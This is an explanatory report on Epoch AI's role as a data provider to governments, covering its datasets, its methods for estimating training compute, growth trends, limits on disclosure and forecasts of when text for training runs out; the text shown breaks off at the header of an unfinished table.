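# Epoch AI as a data provider to governments

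## What Epoch AI is and why governments use its figures

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that measures how much computing power, hardware, data and money go into artificial intelligence, and how capable the resulting systems are. It publishes most of its findings as open datasets, along with short analyses and longer forecasts. Government departments, regulators, central banks and international bodies use these figures, largely because few public bodies measure the same things.

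Epoch AI cannot oblige companies to answer its questions, as a national statistics office usually can. It uses information that companies, journalists and planning authorities publish, along with satellite images, and estimates what is missing. How far governments can rely on those estimates depends on how the institute makes them, who pays for them and what officials use them for.

### From volunteers to an institute

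Epoch AI began with Jaime Sevilla, who started a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and could find nobody systematically tracking trends in machine learning, according to Henshall's (2024) Time magazine profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*. Sevilla and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, spent their spare hours reading hundreds of papers and recording how much computation and data each significant model had used. The job was too big for two people, so Sevilla paused the PhD and called for volunteers. *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI's description of itself, dates the volunteer group to 2021.

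Their first big result came early the next year, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). They collected 123 milestone systems, the oldest from the 1950s, and estimated the computation used to train each one. That amount doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and roughly every six months after that.

Earlier attempts to measure this had produced very different answers. A 2018 OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year. A follow-up by another researcher added seven newer models and found a doubling time of over two years, or growth of at most about 40% a year. A government would plan very differently depending on which figure it used. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one line through what looked like two groups of models.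 One group was a run of very large models that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the other was everything else. They had first sorted the models into these groups by intuition and admitted that they were not confident in the split, but they released the dataset, so anyone who disagreed with the sorting could redo it.

The paper spread quickly. *Announcing Epoch*, the 2022 founding notice, already cited coverage by The Economist, the statistics site Our World in Data and the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries that advises its members on policy. In April 2022 the group met at a retreat, decided to become an organisation and picked its name with the help of a Twitter poll. The paper's six authors were all among the seven founders. Their stated mission, narrower than today's, was to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that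 changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

At first Epoch AI was not a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status and handling its money. Epoch AI left its sponsor in early 2025 and became an independent nonprofit with its own board, according to its impact report for that year (Epoch AI, 2026). It is still small, with 13 employees in mid-2024 and 21 full-time staff in the 2025 report. It spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before. The staff has probably grown since the report, as Built In NYC's *Epoch AI*, an undated job-board profile, lists 30 employees.

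### What the figures count

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, so people measure both training data and everyday use in tokens.

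Training and inference both use compute, which can mean either the amount of calculation a job takes or the hardware capacity to do it. The amount is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second without a break, they would need about two billion years to do that many.

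Specialised chips make this much computation feasible. Most are GPUs, processors originally designed for computer graphics, though Google designs its own kind, the TPU. One Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs around a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, and developers link tens of thousands of chips for a large training run.

None of this directly measures what a model can do. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to score and compare models. As models improve, researchers learn little about new ones from their scores on old benchmarks. Compute, however, can be counted on the same scale across decades. Sevilla and colleagues named compute, data and better algorithms as the three drivers of progress, and chose compute because it was the easiest to quantify. It is therefore a proxy for capability, and officials who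 use it can misjudge a model where the two don't match.

### The information gap

Only the people who trained a model know how much compute it took. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla, now the director, argues that by default most information about AI stays with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. The institute exists to give them a fuller and earlier one.

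Developers choose what to publish about their models, and they often choose to be vague. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the page for its main database, mentions developers who give a training time of "months" or a dataset of "trillions" of data points, which could fit a wide range of true values. Developers leave out other facts entirely. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an analysis of the chips behind leading American and Chinese models, found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. For instance, news reports have widely said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains on Huawei's chips, but its technical reports do not mention them. Epoch AI cannot fill all these gaps in disclosure. According to the same analysis, Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed models, meaning those whose developers do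 not release the model's files.

Chip makers are not much more forthcoming about their sales, although Nvidia has disclosed more than the others. The total number of AI chips in the world is therefore also an estimate.

The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI both set a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which stricter rules apply to a model. To choose that level, officials need to know roughly which models exceed it and how fast that group will grow. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, told Henshall that Epoch AI's database had been invaluable to policymakers doing this work and that no other was as exhaustive or rigorous. Heim knows the field well, but he is not a neutral source because he co-founded Epoch AI. Stronger evidence of the database's value is that governments with their own statistical agencies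 cite it.

### The datasets

Epoch AI's data hub opened with two collections, the larger of which listed about 800 models. It now has more than a dozen, which together cover the AI industry from chips to finished products.

Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* describes each type of AI chip. *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the designers have delivered, and *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) explains a companion estimate of who owns them. Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, so Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute five of them use, as explained in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). *AI Data Centers* covers the sites that house the chips. It replaces *GPU Clusters*, an older list that people can still download but that Epoch AI no longer recommends. Epoch AI also publishes data on the models themselves, on the companies' finances and staffing (in *AI companies*),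 and on the models' abilities. It summarizes abilities in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from the many benchmarks listed in *Included benchmarks*.

| Dataset | What it counts | Approximate size | Raw sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Models | Models since 1950, with training compute, data and other details | Over 3,500 models | Research papers, press releases, news |
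| Machine Learning Hardware | Types of AI chip, with speed and price | Over 180 chips | Makers' datasheets, news, price archives |
| AI Chip Sales | Chip deliveries per quarter | Five designers, from 2022 | Company earnings, analysts' estimates, media |
| AI Chip Owners | Who holds the world's AI compute | Major companies and customer groups | Company disclosures, analysts' estimates |
| AI Data Centers | Power, compute capacity and cost of each site | 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment | Satellite images, permits |
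| GPU Clusters (retired) | Large groups of linked chips | Over 500 clusters | Papers, news, lists of supercomputers |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combined benchmark scores | 264 models, 59 benchmarks | Own tests, outside leaderboards, developers' scores |
| AI Companies | Revenue, funding, staff, compute | Selected leading developers | Company disclosures, executives' statements, media |

The last column is the most important. Only the satellite images and Epoch AI's own model tests are observations it makes without relying on a company's account of itself. Nearly everything else comes from what companies, analysts or reporters chose to publish. Epoch AI gathers this material, checks the sources against each other and estimates what is missing.

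Epoch AI also offers smaller datasets on chip components, software vulnerabilities and the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American survey panellists, and it continues to add more. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) used the institute's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, to introduce a country-by-country account of where AI chips end up. That month the institute was also keeping a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic.

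### How a figure reaches a government

The simplest way for governments to get Epoch AI's figures is to download them. *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers the model database as a spreadsheet-style file, which the institute updates daily and lets anyone reuse if they give credit. A civil servant can open the file within a minute, without having to tell anyone.

By mid-2024, the Dutch government's strategy paper on generative AI had cited Epoch AI's work, as had a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI that the British government commissioned. Epoch AI lists a Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI among the 2025 documents that refer to it.

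Epoch AI's figures often reach governments through other organizations. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, is both a client of Epoch AI and a heavy user of its data. Think tanks also pass the figures on, though on a smaller scale. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said in Epoch AI's 2025 user survey that the center had relied heavily on the GPU cluster database for a report on Germany's compute strategy, which then informed conversations with senior German policymakers. The database's figures originated in press releases or news stories. Epoch AI, which has since retired the database, estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster capacity as of March 2025. Epoch AI thought the sample was broadly representative, which may well be right, but a policymaker who hears Germany's share quoted would want to know how limited the coverage was.

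Staff also present figures in person, and in 2025 they briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, congressional staff in Washington and the British government's AI directorate. Some governments pay for consultations, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the EU AI Office among these clients. The institute prefers projects that it can publish, but it makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. Outsiders can trace a download or a citation back to a dataset and check the number, but they may have nothing to check when the advice is given in a private briefing or consultation.

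Under its stated rules, Epoch AI takes no position on AI policy as an organisation, does not lobby and makes no policy recommendations, although its staff may offer personal opinions. This probably makes its figures more widely used. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a respondent in the same 2025 survey, described the institute as trusted by "all camps" in Washington's AI debates. Epoch AI chose that testimonial for its own impact report, so it is weak evidence of how widely people share the view.

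The rule covers only advice. When deciding what to study or publish, Epoch AI has sometimes weighed the consequences. In the discussion under *Announcing Epoch*, a team member recalled at least three occasions when the group had dropped a project or cut material from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to call attention to a topic.

Informing can also come close to advising. As an example of what the rule permits, Epoch AI says it might estimate how many developers a given compute threshold would cover, and point out that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold. That is formally a statement about consequences, but for an official who has already decided to keep the number small, it is hard to distinguish from a recommendation.

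## The AI models database and the growth of training compute

The model database is Epoch AI's oldest collection. Its main finding is that the training compute of leading AI models has risen roughly four- or fivefold a year for over a decade. The International AI Safety Report and other official documents use that trend. How reliable the growth rate is depends on which models Epoch AI counts and how it estimates their training compute, which most leading developers no longer disclose.

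### Which models count

A model can enter the database if reliable documentation shows that it exists, it learns from data rather than following fixed rules, and someone has trained it. The *Inclusion* section of Epoch AI's documentation includes some borderline examples. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first machines to learn with artificial neurons, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own. A theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not qualify because nobody trained a model for it.

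Many of the trend figures cover a smaller group, the notable models. A model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than one million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually a record score on a recognised benchmark
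- an equivalent level of historical significance
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that the model is at least as notable as the others

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. They counted GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, as state of the art after a comparison with other forecasting models on a weather database that is not itself a benchmark.

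The cost criterion gets stricter as training gets more expensive. Once the most expensive model costs $500 million, a new one needs to cost $5 million to qualify that way. Epoch AI has also changed some of the rules itself. Its 2024 analysis of compute trends required a model to have 1,000 citations. The current documentation requires 5,000, but the database's front page still gives the old number, and none of the three entries in the *Changelog* covers the switch. The term "frontier model" used to cover models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. The front page now uses the top five, although Epoch AI's overview of the dataset still uses the top ten. These changes are small and each is defensible, but anyone who compares today's file with an older publication may be comparing two different groups of models without knowing it.

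Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated Google search, and staff add others from news, conference papers, benchmark leaderboards and the announcements of leading labs. The most prominent releases are usually added within days or weeks, while obscure ones can take months. The database had 3,545 entries in June 2026, and the front page now lists over 3,700. Epoch AI considers its coverage most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 language models and 536 vision models. Coverage of audio and other specialised fields is probably less complete. The database has only 215 models from before 2010, mostly drawn from textbooks and reviews.

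This way of searching probably favours work that is published or discussed in English. Epoch AI partly corrects for this among very large models by checking Chinese leaderboards. A medium-sized model from a country with no leaderboard of its own is easier to miss.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers state their training compute, and Epoch AI then simply copies the figure. Otherwise it has two main methods, both of which Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains with examples. It prefers to count the arithmetic directly, which for most language models comes down to a short formula:

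training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. A second pass, in the opposite direction, works out how each parameter should change. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer runs through the data more than once, its tokens are counted each time. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and for these models Epoch AI counts only the parameters that each token uses.

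Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta documented it well. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is also the figure in Epoch AI's database.

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

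Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so on large runs utilization is typically 30–50%. Developers often don't report utilization. When they don't, Epoch AI uses a value from comparable models, which is why it trusts this method less.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. In that time, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed, or between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 5.6 × 10²⁵ at 30–50% utilization. The first method's answer falls inside that range and implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. The second calculation is a real check on the first because they share no inputs, though Meta supplied the inputs for both.

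### When a developer discloses nothing

OpenAI released GPT-4o two months before Llama 3.1 405B and did not disclose enough information for either calculation. Epoch AI therefore estimated GPT-4o's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collected scores for models whose training compute it already knew, fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and read off how much compute would normally produce GPT-4o's score. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks.

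Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, so old and inefficient models would distort the curves. Epoch AI limited the comparison group to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as for Llama 3.1 405B. The GPT-4o figure is less certain and could easily be off by a factor of two or more, though the two entries look equally reliable in a spreadsheet. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gave GPT-4o a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true value was lower and a 10% chance that it was higher.

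Epoch AI tested the benchmark method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵, about a third too low. For DeepSeek-V2 it gave more than four times the true value. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B it gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, an error of less than twofold that still put the model on the wrong side of the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵. The test may also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because all the models in it had known compute, and developers who disclose nothing may have more efficient techniques that they want to keep private.

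The benchmark method also fails for reasoning models, which raise their scores by using extra inference compute to work through a problem before they answer. A high score therefore no longer implies a large training run. In a mid-2025 list of very large models, Epoch AI left the training compute figure blank for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it judged that each had probably passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because each was likely built on a strong earlier model and the companies had plenty of chips.

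Epoch AI's estimates for other closed models depend on leaks. Its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

The database has a label for how far off each entry might be:

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 either way | Reported figures, or one mild assumption such as utilization |
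| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | An ambiguous detail, such as the number format the chips used |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

The upper end of a speculative entry's range is therefore almost a thousand times the lower end. Such an entry is still informative, because notable models since 2010 range from about 10¹⁴ to more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is of little use for deciding whether a particular model exceeds a limit.

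Estimates for closed models also change after publication. The mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The dataset behind Epoch AI's trend for notable models, which runs to September 2025, gives 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times as much. Both numbers are still online, and an official could cite either in good faith.

### How fast training compute grows

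Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date. The slope gives the factor by which compute multiplies each year. If that factor is *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*, so growth of 4x a year means doubling every six months.

Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 result, a doubling roughly every six months since 2010, came from 98 notable models. Epoch AI has since refitted the line with much more data and has drawn separate lines for narrower groups:

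| Models | Period | Sample | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, 2022 paper | 2010–2022 | 98 models | 4.4x (3.8–5.3, a 95% interval) | 5.6 months |
| Notable, 2024 update | 2010–May 2024 | 333 models | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Notable, later update | 2010–September 2025 | 428 models | 4.7x (4.3–5.2) | 5.4 months |
| Frontier, all kinds | 2010–May 2024 | Top 10 at release | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
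| Frontier, all kinds | 2018–May 2024 | Top 10 at release | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | All with estimates | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | Top 5 at release | 5x (4–6) | 5.2 months |

The headline on Epoch AI's page for the later update puts growth in training compute at 4.4x a year, but the results table further down puts it at 4.7x. Most likely somebody refitted the line and didn't update the headline. The difference is well within the margin of error, but people quote the 4.4x figure.

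The rates differ mainly because they describe different groups of models. Notable models vary widely in training compute. In 2023 they ranged from PeptideBERT, a small biology model trained with 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used about a billion times as much. Release date accounts for only 60% of the variation among notable models. The largest models follow their trend much more closely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits a trend of 4.8x a year to frontier models, which accounts for 91% of the variation.

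Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year because they were catching up with the largest AI models. They started small in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all of them now use. They grew very fast until about 2020, when the biggest of them became the biggest AI models of any kind. Epoch AI found that growth in the top language models then slowed to about 5x a year.

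The growth rate also depends on which models are counted. The 2022 paper identified large models by how far they stood above the average of their time. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives 3.7x a year for the largest models, compared with 5.3x under the simpler top-ten rule. The 4.2x rate since 2018 leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, which used most of their compute to play simulated games against themselves, and including them lowers it to 3.3x. Epoch AI reports all of this in its 2024 article and says it is not confident in its reading of the slowdown. It recommended a summary figure of 4–5x a year, which is sensible given how much the exact number depends on such choices. The intervals in the table mostly reflect how widely the models scatter around the trend line and don't include the uncertainty from these choices.

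The intervals also get very wide over short periods. Using only notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. A government can't use this data to determine whether growth has slowed in the past two years.

Epoch AI checked the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, at growth rates of 4x and 5x a year. This gave between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra that December. The estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, match these projections well, but the 4–5x range came partly from data that included both models. With only the data available before GPT-3, a forecaster could have chosen any rate from 3x to 7x a year, which over three and a half years gives growth of anywhere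 from about 50-fold to about 900-fold.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on 5 November 2026, still puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI names is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend had continued from there, the largest run by November 2026 would have been around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as large. Perhaps nobody has done a run of that size, but it is at least as likely that somebody has come closer to it than Grok 4 did and not published the details, so Grok 4 may be only the largest known run.

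Epoch AI has also broken the growth down into its sources. For frontier models since 2018, developers increased the number of chips by about 1.7x a year and the length of training runs by 1.5x, and the chips themselves became about 1.4x faster each year. Few developers report utilization, but it seems to have barely changed across the 22 models with a figure. Training runs cannot keep getting longer forever, because a run that takes years would produce a model that is obsolete by the time it is finished. Epoch AI estimated that the amount of compute a run of exactly one year could use grew by 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval from 2.3x to 4.3x. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute may therefore fall to about that rate, even if companies keep buying chips as fast as before.

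### What falling disclosure does to the trend

Developers used to publish most of the inputs to these calculations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 without training code. Reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, which the AI Index attributes at least partly to the missing data.

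The AI Index treats training compute as an exception because outsiders can, to some extent, estimate it independently. Without parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours, they have to rely on benchmark scores, leaks and remarks by executives. The AI Index acknowledges that the recent comparison of training compute between American and Chinese models cannot be fully substantiated, because the American figures are not reported directly.

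Epoch AI's trend for notable models leaves out any model without a compute estimate. Its dataset contains only 22 models from the first nine months of 2025, and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are not among them. The remaining models are disproportionately ones whose developers publish technical details, and many of these are much smaller than the four missing models.

Epoch AI says it assumes that its estimates are unbiased and that the noise does not substantially affect the results. This is reasonable for random errors, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out across hundreds of models. An error that inflates every figure equally also leaves the slope of the trend line unchanged. But an error that grows over time would change the slope, and the benchmark method can produce one. As algorithms improve, newer models reach a given score with less compute, so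 curves fitted to older models overstate what the newer ones used. Epoch AI recognised this problem with Gemini 2.0 Pro and declined to give a figure for that model. It also marks entries by estimation method, so researchers can remove the benchmark-based ones and see whether the slope changes. Anyone who relates compute to benchmark performance has to remove them, because otherwise the result would be circular.

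### Counting models by country

The AI Index also uses the database to count notable models by country. For 2025 it counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and 1 each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

Stanford HAI cautions that Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the dataset does not include every model. It also notes that the count for a given year can change between editions because Epoch AI keeps adding old and new models. The 2026 edition uses a snapshot from 12 February. A model counts toward every country where at least one author works at an institution, so a model from an international team can count toward two or more countries.

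The top of the table is probably right in broad terms, since no plausible change of rules would put South Korea ahead of the United States. The numbers further down mean very little, because Britain and France have one model each, and a single staff decision about whether a model is notable could double either total. Even the American figure depends heavily on one company, as OpenAI accounts for 19 models in the AI Index's count by organisation. Epoch AI usually enters only the version of a model that used the most compute, but it includes other versions if they are also notable, so its staff have more of these decisions to make when a company releases many variants.

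Different selection rules can produce very different counts. In September 2025 Epoch AI also published a count of all the large-scale models it knew of, defined as those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The count was 45 for the European Union and 41 for Britain. It covers several years and does not depend on citations or records, so it does not contradict the AI Index. A British minister could cite either source's number and correctly credit Epoch AI's data.

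The criteria also affect the balance between companies and universities. The AI Index reports 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Much of this gap is real, since few universities can pay for a large training run, but some of it may be due to timing. A paper needs years to collect 5,000 citations, so new models qualify mainly through cost, users or record scores, all of which favor companies. The 2025 gap will narrow slightly as academic models that prove influential are added.

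Epoch AI's priorities will make future country counts harder to interpret. In its plans for 2026, published that January, Epoch AI said it would concentrate on top AI organisations worldwide, with "less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". This will barely affect measurements of the growth rate of frontier models, and it is a reasonable choice for a small staff facing thousands of new models a year. But nearly every country outside the United States and China does most of its AI development below the frontier. If Canada or France drops to zero in a later edition of the AI Index, it will be hard to tell whether its labs produced fewer models or Epoch AI's coverage of them had shrunk.

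### Compute after the initial training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts enormous amounts of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it skills such as following instructions and solving problems. Until recently, pre-training took about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most models, so an estimate that covered only pre-training was close enough to the total.

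That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to make post-training far more productive and used them to build reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the new techniques let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training, the new methods would have matched its performance with $20 million in pre-training and the same $2 million in post-training. These numbers are rough, and the saving varies by benchmark.

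This is the basis for Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less than its predecessor, and each whole-number generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because that gave better returns. Doing the same at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

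The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model. Epoch AI's two figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of three, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the exact numbers are uncertain. Its estimate of which model used more compute is a well-informed judgement.

The estimate also covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Training compute, as Epoch AI defines it, therefore excludes most of the compute used to develop a model.

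It is also becoming harder to define the final run. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total. Epoch AI raises this question without settling it, and deals with the problem in its database by recording more detail. The main figure includes the pre-training compute of any base model the developer built on, while fine-tuning compute has its own column. A March 2026 copy of the database on the data-sharing site DataHub also has columns for post-training compute and for the compute used to generate synthetic data. Developers rarely disclose either figure, so the usefulness of these columns depends on the estimates Epoch AI can find.

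In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon use about as much compute as pre-training, and further growth would again require larger training runs overall. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said shortages of good training data could prevent this.

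The models trained with the most compute were often not the most capable. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4. An official who assumed that the most capable models followed the 5x-a-year trend would have greatly overestimated their training compute.

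## How much text is left to train on: a forecast and its revisions

To use more training compute, a developer needs a larger model, more text, or both. Training sets have grown far faster than people write new text. If both trends continue, some model will eventually be trained on all public text, and Epoch AI has twice forecast when. In 2022 it warned that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. In 2024 it counted far more text as usable and put the date between 2026 and 2032.

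### The 2022 warning

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the stock of text with two projections of how fast developers would use it. One projection continued the past growth of language training sets, which had doubled about every 16 months. The other was based on forecasts of training compute. Research at DeepMind had suggested that the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the compute would want twice the text.

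The size of the stock depends heavily on which text is counted. For everything people write online or record in speech, the estimate ran from 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ words. But developers preferred higher-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, code, news, Wikipedia and web pages that readers had upvoted, so the group estimated that stock separately. It began with papers, books and code, which it could count. About 170 million papers of 6,000 words each come to a trillion words. Digitised books added between 0.6 and 1.8 trillion words, and public code between 0.3 and 4.2 trillion. These three sources made up 30–50% of existing high-quality training sets, so the group scaled up their total to estimate the whole. It arrived at 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion, compared with about 2 trillion in the largest training set at the time.

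The historical projection had high-quality text running out in mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025, and the compute projection put the date a few months earlier. Lower-quality text would last until about 2032 on one projection and 2040 on the other.

In a 2022 summary for Epoch AI's website, *Will we run out of ML data?*, the group called its own assumptions "unrealistic" because they left out any major improvement in how efficiently models learn from data. It put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%. This estimate is an informed guess based on a poll of some of the staff, but it is much less alarming than the dates alone.

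### A stock thirty times larger

In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) released a rewritten version under the same main title. They no longer built the estimate up from books and papers. They started from the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, and adjusted for quality and repetition:

usable stock ≈ text on the indexed web × share kept after filtering × useful repeats

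Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Filtering out duplicates and low-quality text leaves 10–40% of it. Developers can train on the same text several times before repetition stops helping, which multiplies the effective stock by up to five. If they keep a fifth of the text and use it three times, for example, they have the equivalent of 510 × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

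The median date for using all of this text is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A model that made the best use of its compute would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train on the whole stock, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the web summary of the 2024 version, attributes the revision to two research findings from 2023. The first, that carefully filtered web text trains better models than hand-picked collections, raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The second, that models can learn from repeated text, raised it another two to five times. Together they raise the old estimate of about 10 trillion tokens to 100–250 trillion, which explains most, but not quite all, of the increase to 300 trillion.

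The first finding undermined the 2022 method, which assumed that the makeup of a good training set would stay the same. The method estimated how much text developers could collect if books, papers and code remained 30–50% of the mix. That limit no longer applied once developers learned that they could use much more web text without making their models worse.

A thirtyfold increase in the estimated stock of text moved the median date by only about four years, partly because the estimated growth of training sets also rose, from about 1.7x a year to 2.4x (range 1.9x to 3.0x). Thirty times as much text lasts an extra 3.9 years at the new rate, compared with 6.4 years at the old one.

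### How the date moves with the growth rate

Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, is a convenient starting point because Meta disclosed that it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. The estimated stock of text is 20 times as large. If training sets grow by a factor of *g* each year, they reach the size of the stock after log 20 ÷ log *g* years. At 2.5x a year, that takes 3.3 years, until mid-2027.

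Other published growth rates imply quite different dates. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) cites Epoch AI for a doubling every eight months, or 2.8x a year. Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes gives 3.7x a year, possibly because its data go back to 2010, when training sets were tiny and had room to grow faster.

| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Years from 15 to 300 trillion tokens | Date |
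|---|---|---|---|
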